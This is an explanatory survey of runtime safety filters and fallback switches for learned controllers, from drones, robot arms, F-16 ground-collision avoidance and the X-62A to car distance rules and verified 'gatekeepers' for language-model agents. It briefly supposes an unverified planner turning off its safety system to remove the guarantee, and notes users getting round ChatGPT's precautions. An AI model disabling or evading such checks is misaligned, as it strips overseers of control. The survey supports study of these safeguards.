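Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay, and $n$ is the number of states. Earning $r_{\max}$ at every step forever gives a discounted total of $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If a fixed switching rule ever violates the safety constraint, it does so within $n$ steps, so even the discounted penalty exceeds any reward it could earn, and its total is negative. If the best achievable total is zero or more, the switching rule that achieves it is therefore safe. In the experiments, $n$ was the maximum number of steps in a run. With $\gamma=0.995$ and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,500 times $r_{\max}$.

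At every decision, the baseline computed the vehicle's reachable set under the untrusted controller and switched away from that controller if the set included an unsafe state. The table shows the share of time each switching method left the untrusted controller in charge, averaged over 100 random scenarios per task, and how long a decision took in one typical set-up.

| Task | Use, learned switch | Use, reachability | Time, learned switch | Time, reachability |
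|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65% | 20% | 3.6 ms | 4.9 ms |
| Vehicle following a curved path | 57% | 7% | 3.3 ms | 40 ms |
| The same with an obstacle | 53% | 78% | 3.4 ms | 97 ms |
| Aircraft among ground obstacles | 89% | 48% | 3.8 ms | 193 ms |
| Four followers | 47% | 54% | 6.2 ms | 876 ms |

Neither switch caused a violation in these scenarios. In the third and fifth tasks, the learned switch was more restrictive than the baseline, so training had not found the best rule and the theorem about it did not apply. The researchers had also picked the network from those that had no violations in evaluation. The evidence for the learned switch's safety therefore comes from testing, and 100 runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%.

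The baseline was also weaker than a proper Simplex switch. Except in cruise control, it checked whether the predicted states were safe, not whether the safety controller could recover from them. The gains in the table therefore don't measure how much a learned switch would improve on a sound one.

### Certified tracking of diffusion plans

A diffusion planner starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a path remains. Such networks can have millions of parameters, but the tools that prove properties of networks can handle only a few hundred neurons. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, therefore leave the planner unverified and use a second, small network to steer the machine along the plan. In most tests this network has two hidden layers of eight neurons. Once the plan is fixed, verification involves only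 the small network, the machine's equations, the starting state and the disturbances.

The software treats the whole run of 100 control steps as one long formula. It then encloses every nonlinear operation between two straight lines. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the output is never below 0 and never above $(x+1)/2$. Combining these lines through the formula gives linear limits on the state $x_k$ at each step $k$:

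$$\underline\Gamma_k(x_0,w)\;\le\;x_k\;\le\;\overline\Gamma_k(x_0,w),$$

where $x_0$ is the starting state and $w$ the sequence of disturbances. The smallest value of the lower limit and the largest value of the upper one are easy to find because both are linear. They define a box that contains every state the machine can be in at step $k$. If all the boxes stay clear of obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal region, the plan is safe from every permitted start.

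Bounding all the steps together helps. Suppose each step rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees. An upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If the software draws a new box after each step, the box after ten steps is 32 times as wide as the true set, which has not grown. Bounding the combined rotation avoids this build-up.

Even so, the computation took about two minutes per plan for a six-variable drone, too long to do in flight. The software therefore builds a library beforehand. It draws plans from the diffusion planner, computes the boxes for each and keeps the plans that pass. At run time, it works as follows:

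1. The diffusion planner proposes a plan from the machine's current state.
2. The software finds the stored plan with the smallest total squared distance from the proposal.
3. The small network steers the machine along the stored plan.

The diffusion planner can thus only influence which certified plan the machine follows, so the guarantee holds for any planner, as it does with a library of funnels. The machine also follows the planner's proposals more closely as the library grows. If each draw lands close to a given safe proposal with probability $p$, then after $C$ draws the library contains a close match with probability at least $1-e^{-pC}$. For $p=0.02$, 150 draws give at least a 95% chance of a close match. This result assumes that no disturbances act on the machine and that plans close to the proposal also pass the safety check.

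Nath and colleagues measured the benefit on the six-variable drone with plans from two kinds of generative planner, diffusion and a related technique called flow matching. When the drone carried out the plans without feedback, 78.5% of the diffusion plans and 68.5% of the flow-matching plans were safe. Following the same plans with the small network raised these rates to 94.4% and 81.5%. The library made every start in the tested region provably safe. The difference was larger for a simulated wheeled robot whose planner was a vision-language model. Following the model's plans directly was safe in 16% of 50 trials, while the certified plans were safe from the whole starting region.

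The largest test used a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, which flew for five seconds through a five-metre cube, going around a sphere with a radius of one metre. The software certified a plan from a diffusion model for this flight in 36 minutes. In two demonstrations on a real wheeled robot, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned routes from an image and a written instruction, and the robot stayed inside the computed boxes.

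Another of their tests shows why a low violation count is weak evidence of safety. In one million simulated flights along one plan, only seven hit an obstacle, whereas the computed boxes overlapped the obstacle immediately. A test of 10,000 flights would have had a 93% chance of finding no collision. If the boxes don't overlap an obstacle, a collision is impossible within the model, but an overlap doesn't prove that a collision is possible, because the boxes are larger than the true reachable sets.

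The certificate depends on a known disturbance bound, known obstacles and the robot starting inside the certified region. If the obstacles move between runs, the software can recheck a set of stored boxes in 0.12 seconds. In unfamiliar surroundings, a robot may have no stored plan that fits, and the software can't produce a new certified plan that quickly.

### Search in a learned world model

All the methods above need a model of the machine's motion for their proofs or predictions. A robot that acts on camera images may have only a *world model*, a network that predicts how its internal summary of the scene will change if the robot follows a given plan. *Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to such a network without retraining it. A small additional network scores each predicted step for risk. If every step passes, the robot follows the proposed plan unchanged.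 Otherwise the software searches 385 alternatives and, among those that pass, chooses the one closest to the proposed plan.

The usual measure of closeness makes the robot stall. Suppose the proposal heads straight at a wall with speed $v$, and the robot could instead move along the wall with speed $w$. The squared distance from the proposal is $v^2+w^2$, which is smallest if the robot stops. Adding a term for the change in speed gives

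$$v^2+w^2+(w-v)^2,$$

which is smallest at $w=v/2$, so the robot slides past the wall at half speed.

The table compares the original planner with the filtered one in simulation. A safe arrival reaches the goal without a violation on the way.

| Task | Violations, original | Violations, filtered | Safe arrivals, original | Safe arrivals, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 21.5% | 2.3% | 75.5% | 88.2% |
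| Reaching with a jointed arm | 84.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% | 50.2% |
| Unseen mazes | 50.0% | 8.6% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| Moving a cube | 2.3% | 1.1% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 16.5% | 15.4% | 75.6% | 75.7% |

The filter greatly reduced violations in the first three tasks but hardly helped with the block. A competing method, which switched to a separate recovery mode, had fewer violations on the arm (22.0%) and in the mazes (3.1%), but it arrived safely in only 58.1% of maze runs.

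Deng and colleagues prove that skipping the search when the proposal passes gives exactly the same behaviour as searching at every step. This result concerns efficiency and doesn't guarantee safety, because both versions carry out a dangerous plan if the risk network wrongly passes it. In offline tests, the network detected 95% of the hazardous plans for the arm and 79% of those for the cube.

The arm's 38% violation rate is surprisingly high for a detector that catches 95% of hazards. The search may be partly responsible, because it looks for alternatives close to a plan that has just failed. Many of these are probably dangerous too, and a violation can follow if the network wrongly passes just one. Wan and colleagues described the same problem with retries, though here the filter does the retrying.

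The simulator's collision rule also affected the results. In the two-room task, an agent that hits a wall normally slides along it and can still reach the goal. In a separate test, the original planner reached the goal in 67.7% of runs under this rule, but in 39.0% when contact stopped the agent. The filtered planner reached it in 54.0% of runs under both rules, because none of its successful runs touched a wall. Arrival rates alone would therefore have made the filter look harmful in the ordinary simulator.

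### Filters for robot foundation models

A filter for a vision-language-action model, or for any other policy that acts on images, must be given a way to locate things and a definition of failure. For collisions, simple geometry can supply both. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* represents the robot's hand and each object as an ellipsoid, tracks the ellipsoids during the task and keeps the hand's ellipsoid apart from the obstacles' ellipsoids. If no command can keep them apart, the robot makes an emergency stop.

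Geometry helps little when the failure is spilling the contents of a bag. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) compute safety values in the *latent space* of a world model, which consists of the model's internal summaries. People label recorded images as failures or not, a classifier learns from the labels, and reinforcement learning uses the classifier to approximate the HJ value function. The team tested filters based on such values on a real robot arm, where a diffusion policy had to pick up an open bag.

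Without a filter, the policy spilled the bag's contents. A filter that switched to a learned safety policy at the last moment prevented the spill but kept the robot from lifting the bag. The team's barrier filter, LatentCBF, instead guided the policy to a safer grip. The robot completed the task safely in 80% of runs with LatentCBF, compared with 38% with the switching filter.

The improvement required two changes in training. A classifier's output jumps from "safe" to "failure", so the values built on it are nearly the same for all actions until just before the failure, and a barrier filter can't tell which correction would help. The team therefore trained the classifier to change gradually. They prove that the steepness $L_V$ of the value function then has a limit:

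$$L_V\le L_\ell\,\max\Big\{1,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\},$$

where $L_\ell$ is the steepness of the classifier's output, $L_f$ measures how fast nearby states can move apart in one step, and $\gamma L_f$ must be less than 1. This guarantees a smooth value function but not a correct one.

The second change was to include the diffusion policy's actions in the training data, because a value network trained only on the safety policy's cautious actions evaluates the task policy's actions poorly. This makes the filter less independent of the planner. The filter is most reliable for the policy whose actions it was trained on, and it may evaluate a new policy's actions incorrectly.

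Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that takes its safety rule as a written instruction, such as "avoid the milk box". The filter uses the internal features of $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model, but in simulation it corrected separate controllers that ignored the instruction. In a task where the arm had to move a block past obstacles, the filter reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 46%, but success also fell, from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped fell from 62% to 6%.

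Even with the exact positions of all objects, the filter allowed collisions in 46% of the block-moving runs, so better perception alone would not have solved the problem. The filter did respond to the instruction: in a separate test, the arm hit the named object in 26% of runs but touched an unnamed one in 74%. With objects that the filter had not seen in training, the collision rate doubled to 52%.

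Tabbara and colleagues also examined whether existing vision-language models could be used to define failure. They showed eleven models 250 images of failures and 250 of safe states. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe states but only 56% of the failures. Two others classified every image as safe. A filter trained on such labels would treat many failures as safe, even if the rest of the computation were done carefully.

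### Pressure on the boundary

None of these experiments tests increasingly capable planners within the same envelope, so they give only indirect evidence on whether a more capable planner pushes harder against the boundary. Haroon and colleagues came closest by raising the reward for long intervals in 11 steps. The agents moved towards the longest intervals the machine could tolerate. At high rewards, some exceeded that limit, causing the filter to intervene constantly and performance to collapse. The published results for these agents come from versions saved before the collapse. Agents trained with a different algorithm reached similar intervals on the three smaller machines without triggering the filter. How hard an agent pushes therefore depends on its reward and training method as well as its ability.

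This pressure reduces performance but not safety when the filter is sound. A learned filter can also let it reduce safety, because an agent operating near the boundary is more exposed to the filter's errors. In the maze experiments of Deng and colleagues, the rule that kept the robot moving past walls raised safe arrivals from 72.1% to 75.8% in a controlled comparison, but violations also rose from 7.6% to 9.1%.

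The library of Nath and colleagues is the only one of these designs in which the absence of violations follows from a proof about the machine's full model. A stronger planner can't test the limits of this design, because the machine follows only certified plans. For the same reason, a better planner helps little until someone certifies its new plans and adds them to the library.

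## Evidence from aircraft and vehicles in service

Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which works much like a Simplex switch with a human pilot in place of the unverified controller. It leaves the pilot in charge until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then flies a fixed escape manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

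### How Auto GCAS chooses its moment

The system uses a stored map of the terrain and the aircraft's position and velocity, according to Doby's *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (2014). It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began its escape now, rolling to wings level and then pulling 5g. It starts the manoeuvre when this path meets the terrain plus a buffer, and returns control as soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the ground.

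Simple mechanics give the height that the pull requires. At a constant speed $v$, an aircraft that pulls $n$ g out of a dive at angle $\gamma$ loses

$$\Delta h=\frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}.$$

At 400 knots (206 m/s), a 5g pull out of a 45-degree dive uses about 305 metres of height, and the roll before it uses more. A system that started the recovery with exactly this much height left would have no clearance, so it needs a buffer for errors in the map, the measured position and the predicted path.

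The pilots' reactions determined how large that buffer could be. In a 1995 study, they flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a hard recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. After each run they rated its timing and their anxiety. From these ratings, the developers concluded that an activation is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft can recover, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the 45-degree dive, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 218 metres of height, and the allowances for all errors must fit within that height.

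The Auto GCAS developers started from the margin that pilots would tolerate and accepted that the system might not prevent every crash. They ranked "do no harm" first among the requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Designers of a tracking-error bound instead start from the worst case and accept whatever margin it requires.

To avoid doing harm, the system must stay inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for instance, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It must also stay inactive during landings to avoid interfering with them. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or select a low-flying mode, whose smaller buffers give less protection.

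The reason for this order is that the system can't save anyone while it is off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision imminent, would probably make pilots turn the system off. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. Suppose a wider buffer raised this to 100% but caused more false fly-ups. If more than 2% of pilots then flew with the system off, and they were as likely to crash as the others, more pilots would die than with the narrower buffer.

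The off switch and the exclusions also mean that Auto GCAS doesn't meet the conditions of Wan and colleagues' theorem, which requires every command to pass through the filter. Auto GCAS doesn't protect a pilot who passes out while the system is off or the aircraft is flying too slowly. This compromise is acceptable for a pilot who wants to survive, but an unverified planner with the same off switch could remove the guarantee by turning the system off.

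### Counting saves

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto GCAS saved two pilots, one of them in a steep attack on a ground target, within four months of its first installations in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the laboratory and NASA, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots on its *Auto GCAS* page.

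Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). But EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'*, which seems to date from 2022, already reported 12 F-16s saved. Either the system has saved no more F-16s since then, or the company has not updated its public figure.

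Deciding what counts as a save also takes judgement. The Air Force Safety Center credits a version of the system with saving three F-22s, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. Both organisations count a June 2020 case in which a disoriented pilot over Alaska had banked to 135 degrees and was diving at about 600 miles per hour when the system pulled the aircraft up. In December 2016, the system only sounded a warning at 1,540 feet above the sea, and the pilot recovered without further help. The Safety Center counted this case because the pilot would probably have descended too far or hit the water without the warning. The third case was an automatic recovery over the Pacific in 2021. Differences in the software and in the available data seem to explain the disagreement.

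Popular Science reports that in two F-16 cases over Nevada, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it. The Safety Center credits the system with saving both lives. This is plausible, since both pilots had passed out and the system started the recovery, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Comparing aircraft with and without the system could give a better estimate than counting saves, which has no control group. Before the system was introduced, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground caused about a quarter of the Air Force's aircraft losses and three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. When the *EurAsian Times* article appeared, about two thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had the system. The number of ground collisions per flight hour in each group would show how much the crash rate had fallen, although the groups may also differ in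 age, mission and training.

The saves alone can't support the 98% figure either. Even if the system had faced only 12 potential crashes and prevented them all, a true failure rate as high as 22% would be consistent with that record at 95% confidence. The 98% must therefore be based on other evidence, presumably tests or a study of past accidents.

The system must store data about every recovery it starts, so the Air Force should be able to count unwanted activations. Lockheed Martin's page gives the number of saves, but not the number of unwanted activations or of crashes of equipped aircraft. A manufacturer has an obvious reason to publish the first number before the other two. The US Navy will also install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week, and this decision to use it more widely is indirect evidence that pilots tolerate it.

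### The requirements of ASTM F3269

Ground collision avoidance is the first worked example in ASTM F3269, a runtime assurance standard that ASTM International first published in 2017. Another example is an autopilot based on machine learning. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers mainly uncrewed aircraft with a "complex function", meaning any hardware or software that has not gone through the usual aviation assurance process.

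ASTM requires the monitor to continuously evaluate the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's output, or both. The monitor must detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of the safe state, and must select exactly one source of commands at any time. The fallback, called the recovery function, may use only data that an assured component has checked. It must be ready when the monitor selects it and must keep the output within bounds the designer has set in advance. The designer must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

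A monitor is useless where no fallback works, and a fallback is useless where no monitor can detect the problem. ASTM therefore defines the system's coverage as

$$D_{\text{RTA}}=\Big(\bigcup_i D_{\text{RF}_i}\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcup_j D_{\text{M}_j}\Big),$$

where $D_{\text{RF}_i}$ contains the operating points at which recovery function $i$ provably keeps the aircraft safe, and $D_{\text{M}_j}$ those at which monitor $j$ provably detects misbehaviour. Designers must ensure that the system is used only inside this set. Auto GCAS follows a looser rule, since an F-16 may refuel in the air although the escape manoeuvre is unavailable there. During refuelling, safety depends on the pilot, and an unverified autopilot could not take over that role under the standard without another monitor and fallback for refuelling.

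In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's second edition, explain that the monitor, switch and fallback need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed without them. This moves the burden of proof to simpler components but doesn't reduce it. For the most serious failures in commercial aviation, Hobbs and colleagues give a limit of one per billion flight hours. To support that figure at 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so designers have to rely mainly on analysis.

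In return, the developer can update the complex function after certification with little change to the approval, much as a planner-independent guarantee still holds when the planner changes. But ASTM advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

The ASTM standard gives false alarms less weight than Auto GCAS does. It only recommends that the designer define an acceptable rate and set the monitor's threshold to achieve it. An automated planner, unlike a pilot, won't switch the monitor off in annoyance, so there is less reason to make avoiding false alarms the first priority. But an operator whose drone keeps abandoning its missions may still widen the threshold. Compliance means that a design meets the standard's requirements, and only operating data could confirm how often compliant designs fail.

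### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The clearest public case of machine-learning agents flying a fighter is the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. The US Defense Department's research agency DARPA and the Air Force used it in the Air Combat Evolution programme. The agents first fought human pilots in simulators and won all five contests. Defense News (2024) reported that, at that stage, the developers had not yet trained the agents to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from damaging the aircraft.

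AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. In the most demanding ones, the two aircraft flew nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. If 1,200 miles per hour was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart.

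The safety pilots could disengage the agent independently, and they never had to during the dogfights. But with 1.1 seconds left, a pilot could hardly notice a wrong turn, take over and correct it. At that range, safety depended mostly on the agents' earlier decisions, the other aircraft and any automatic limits. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the team had written safety algorithms for the agents and added further fail-safes, and The Debrief mentions rules against collisions with the ground and other aircraft. DARPA stated that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight.

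These accounts do not show how much of the protection came from training and how much from independent software. The difference matters because a learned rule may fail when the agent does, whereas an independent filter would still work. If a filter did intervene, the number of interventions would indicate how much the agents relied on it. Hamilton and colleagues assessed this reliance in their tests by switching the filter off.

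The programme was also small. Kohler reports 21 test flights, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Even if 21 identical flights had needed no interventions, the true intervention rate could still be 13% per flight. These flights weren't identical, since developers sometimes revised the software within a day, so the later agents had an even shorter test record. DARPA has kept the outcome of the dogfights secret, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, so outsiders can't check whether the safety limits made the agents fight less well.

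The tests broadened in 2026. The Aviationist (2026) reported in February on software that evades missiles, which pilots could again disengage. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in April an agent used live infrared sensor data to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put an outside supplier's agent on the X-62 and tested rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

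HAVE HOLIDAYS comes closest to an in-flight test of a planner-independent envelope, because different companies supplied the agent and made the aircraft. But neither Ryan nor Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, says how often the rules intervened or which manoeuvres they blocked, or reports any attempt to make an agent break them. The announcements establish that the team tested such rules in the air, but provide little evidence of how well the rules worked.

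By July, an agent was also flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet. DARPA (2026) announced that the conversion left the jet's core software unchanged and that the pilot could return to human control with a switch. A trained pilot was part of the safety system in all these tests, so the tests provide no direct evidence of how safe the same agents would be with only a verified fallback.

### A distance rule for cars

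Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for automated cars that includes minimum distances to other vehicles. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the rule assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can during its response time $\rho$, then brakes only as hard as it is certain to manage. The required distance is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+.$$

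Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration, $b_r$ is its guaranteed braking and $b_f$ is the front car's maximum braking. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula in this form, although its text wrongly defines $a$ as the front car's acceleration. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes the assumptions correctly.

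Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with $\rho=0.5$ s, $a=3$ m/s², $b_r=6$ m/s² and $b_f=8$ m/s². Then

$$d_{\min}=15+0.4+82.7-56.3=41.8\text{ metres}.$$

The first three terms add up to 98.1 metres, the same distance that the Simplex switch required between this car and a wall. RSS then subtracts the 56.3 metres that the front car needs to stop.

This subtraction greatly shortens the required gap but assumes that the front car won't stop abruptly. If the front car hits a stationary truck and stops at once, the rear car needs the full 98.1 metres. With only 41.8 metres, it would hit the wreck at about 24 m/s, even if it had held its speed during the response time instead of accelerating.

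The parameters matter just as much. The table shows the required gap at 30 m/s with $a=3$ m/s², and the most cars per hour a lane could carry if every car were five metres long and kept exactly this gap.

| Response time | Rear car's guaranteed braking | Front car's hardest braking | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 23.1 m | 3,850 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 41.8 m | 2,310 |
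| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 66.0 m | 1,520 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83.2 m | 1,220 |

These are theoretical limits rather than measurements of traffic, but they show that a designer can triple a lane's capacity, or cut it to a third, by changing only the rule's parameter values. Two cars with different values can therefore both obey RSS and drive very differently. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the values come from traffic laws, regional customs and the vehicles' specifications.

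The rule can also make a car brake when no crash is coming. A car merging between two others at 30 m/s needs a gap of about 89 metres, made up of 41.8 metres in front, 41.8 metres behind and its own length. Cars that keep exactly the required distance leave less than half that gap. If a car merges anyway, the cars behind have to slow down, even if the driver in front does not intend to brake. How often this happens depends on the traffic and on other drivers' behaviour, which the formula cannot predict.

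Some methods reduce the distance a car must keep from other vehicles. To eliminate accidents without reducing traffic throughput, *Vision Zero* (2019) replaces the fixed pattern of accelerating and then braking with any *braking profile*, a function that gives a car's future speed until it stops, so a car that can guarantee a quicker response can follow more closely. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* compares the distances needed to brake and to swerve. A swerving car must also keep its distance from the vehicles in the lane it enters.

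*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a formal proof of the distance rule. In the model, a car that brakes as soon as the distance falls below the minimum always has enough room to stop without colliding. When two cars approach each other in one lane, both must brake. The proof covers every driver that obeys the rule, whether a person, ordinary software or a neural network.

But RSS aims only to keep the car from *causing* accidents, so the car may still be involved in one. If another driver cuts in recklessly and causes a collision, the automated car isn't responsible. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* compares this to a comet hitting the road, which the rule also leaves out. This division may make sense for a court, but a passenger can be hurt whoever is at fault, so counting only the accidents the car caused would overstate how well the envelope protects people.

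The rule can also help assess driving without constraining the car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses it to classify traffic situations as safe or dangerous. A situation is dangerous only if the distances along the road and across it are both too small. Developers can score any learned driver this way, but a good score doesn't mean that anything would stop the driver from breaking the rule later.

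A learned driver runs inside a Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) envelope, in the strict sense, only if verified software computes the safe distances in every control cycle and overrides the network when necessary. It is unclear whether any learned driver now on public roads meets this condition. To settle the question, an operator would have to publish its RSS parameters, the number of overrides per kilometre and the cases in which an override came too late. Operators may be reluctant, because the parameters would reveal how closely their cars follow others and the override rate would reveal how often the network makes mistakes.

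## Language models and software agents: which conditions of the design can be met

In a car or an aircraft, the filter checks commands to a few actuators, and engineers can use mechanics to predict what each command can do. A software *agent* is a program in which a language model runs commands, edits files or sends messages, then uses the results to choose the next step. It is harder to contain because its possible actions include every program it could write and every message it could send, and their effects depend on other computers and on people.

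A planner-independent guarantee for an agent requires the same things as the drone's guarantee: a model of how the world responds, a failure set, a fallback that works, a filter on every channel to the world, and measurements that the agent can't manipulate.

### The case for extending the design

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of powerful AI should have to show that it is safe, and that tests alone can't show this. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for several months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Test results are also only reliable while conditions stay the same. An automated car that drives a million miles safely probably fails less often than once per million miles under the same conditions, but other drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to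 them.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose systems with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the drone, the tracking model and the wind limit make up the world model, the rule against hitting obstacles is the specification, and the reachability computation is the verifier. As in FaSTrack, the guarantee doesn't depend on how developers built the AI or on whether anyone can interpret it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a similar saving, because checking a new AI system against an existing model and specification should take much less work than a complete new round of tests.

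In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to demonstrate frontier AI running behind a verified "gatekeeper" in safety-critical work, and so build agreement that powerful AI should only run that way. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons for changing course. AI progressed faster than expected, so the agency moved £18 million from training specialised models to tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

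Dalrymple, who led the programme at the time, explains the first decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had come to think ARIA would probably select none of the teams applying for the £18 million, because he expected that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities. Neither reason shows that gatekeepers can't work. But the programme, which ends in 2027, now mainly funds proofs about software, and only part of it concerns AI behaviour directly. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active project at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents.

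In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) start from control theory and argue that nobody can judge an AI's output in isolation, because the harm depends on how people respond over time. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. The chatbot has to prevent this several steps ahead, just as the car has to brake well before the wall.

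They describe the conversation as a game between the AI and a virtual opponent, who picks the worst human behaviour that the designer considers possible:

$$V(z_0)=\max_{\pi^{AI}}\;\min_{\pi^{H}}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;\ell(z_t).$$

Here $z_t$ is the AI's internal representation of the situation at step $t$, and $\ell$ measures how far that situation is from failure. The policies $\pi^{AI}$ and $\pi^{H}$ are the rules by which the AI and its human opponent choose actions. If $V$ is zero or more, the AI can avoid failure against every permitted human behaviour.

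A filter lets the language model answer freely as long as a fallback could still keep the conversation safe afterwards. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the filter keeps the conversation safe no matter how the model selects its answers, if the human stays within the assumed bounds and the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed. The same argument justifies the Simplex switch. Bajcsy and Fisac describe how a developer could build such a filter for a language model, but they did not build one.

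### A state and a model of how it evolves

The drone's state consists of ten numbers that instruments can measure. The full state of a conversation includes the outside world and the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI can't observe these directly. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore carry out the analysis on $z$, which a neural network computes from the conversation so far, and let the network learn how $z$ changes with each exchange.

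The representation can capture context that no engineer could list by hand, but the FaSTrack proof starts from known equations, and here the equations are learned. The state also has no physical units, and nobody has a limit on the model's error comparable to "wind of up to 0.1 metres per second". A learned envelope like this has no proof like the one behind a TEB. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and warn that these allow very rare but disastrous events.

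The equation for $V$ weakens the guarantee further because it averages over what the AI may observe next. Suppose an answer leads to a value of 1 in nine cases out of ten and to −5 in the tenth. The average is 0.4, so a monitor based on this equation approves the answer, although in one case out of ten the AI can no longer be sure of avoiding failure. A worst-case guarantee would require using the lowest value over all possible observations, and fewer answers would pass.

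*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish a world model's safety, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions and can persist when the model updates. Even a model that correctly predicts the effects of 99.9% of commands on a computer system might fail to predict that a particular command will delete the backups.

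Some researchers would rather give the filter a model that people can read. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want large neural networks to help build an explicit list of objects, relations and limits, while a Simplex layer with a verified controller keeps the machine safe. The network must also report gaps in its knowledge. A perception network that outputs "pedestrian", for instance, should also output its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which the answer is reliable. They concede that in open surroundings the link between observations and symbols is often incomplete, and that better perception alone can't remove this uncertainty.

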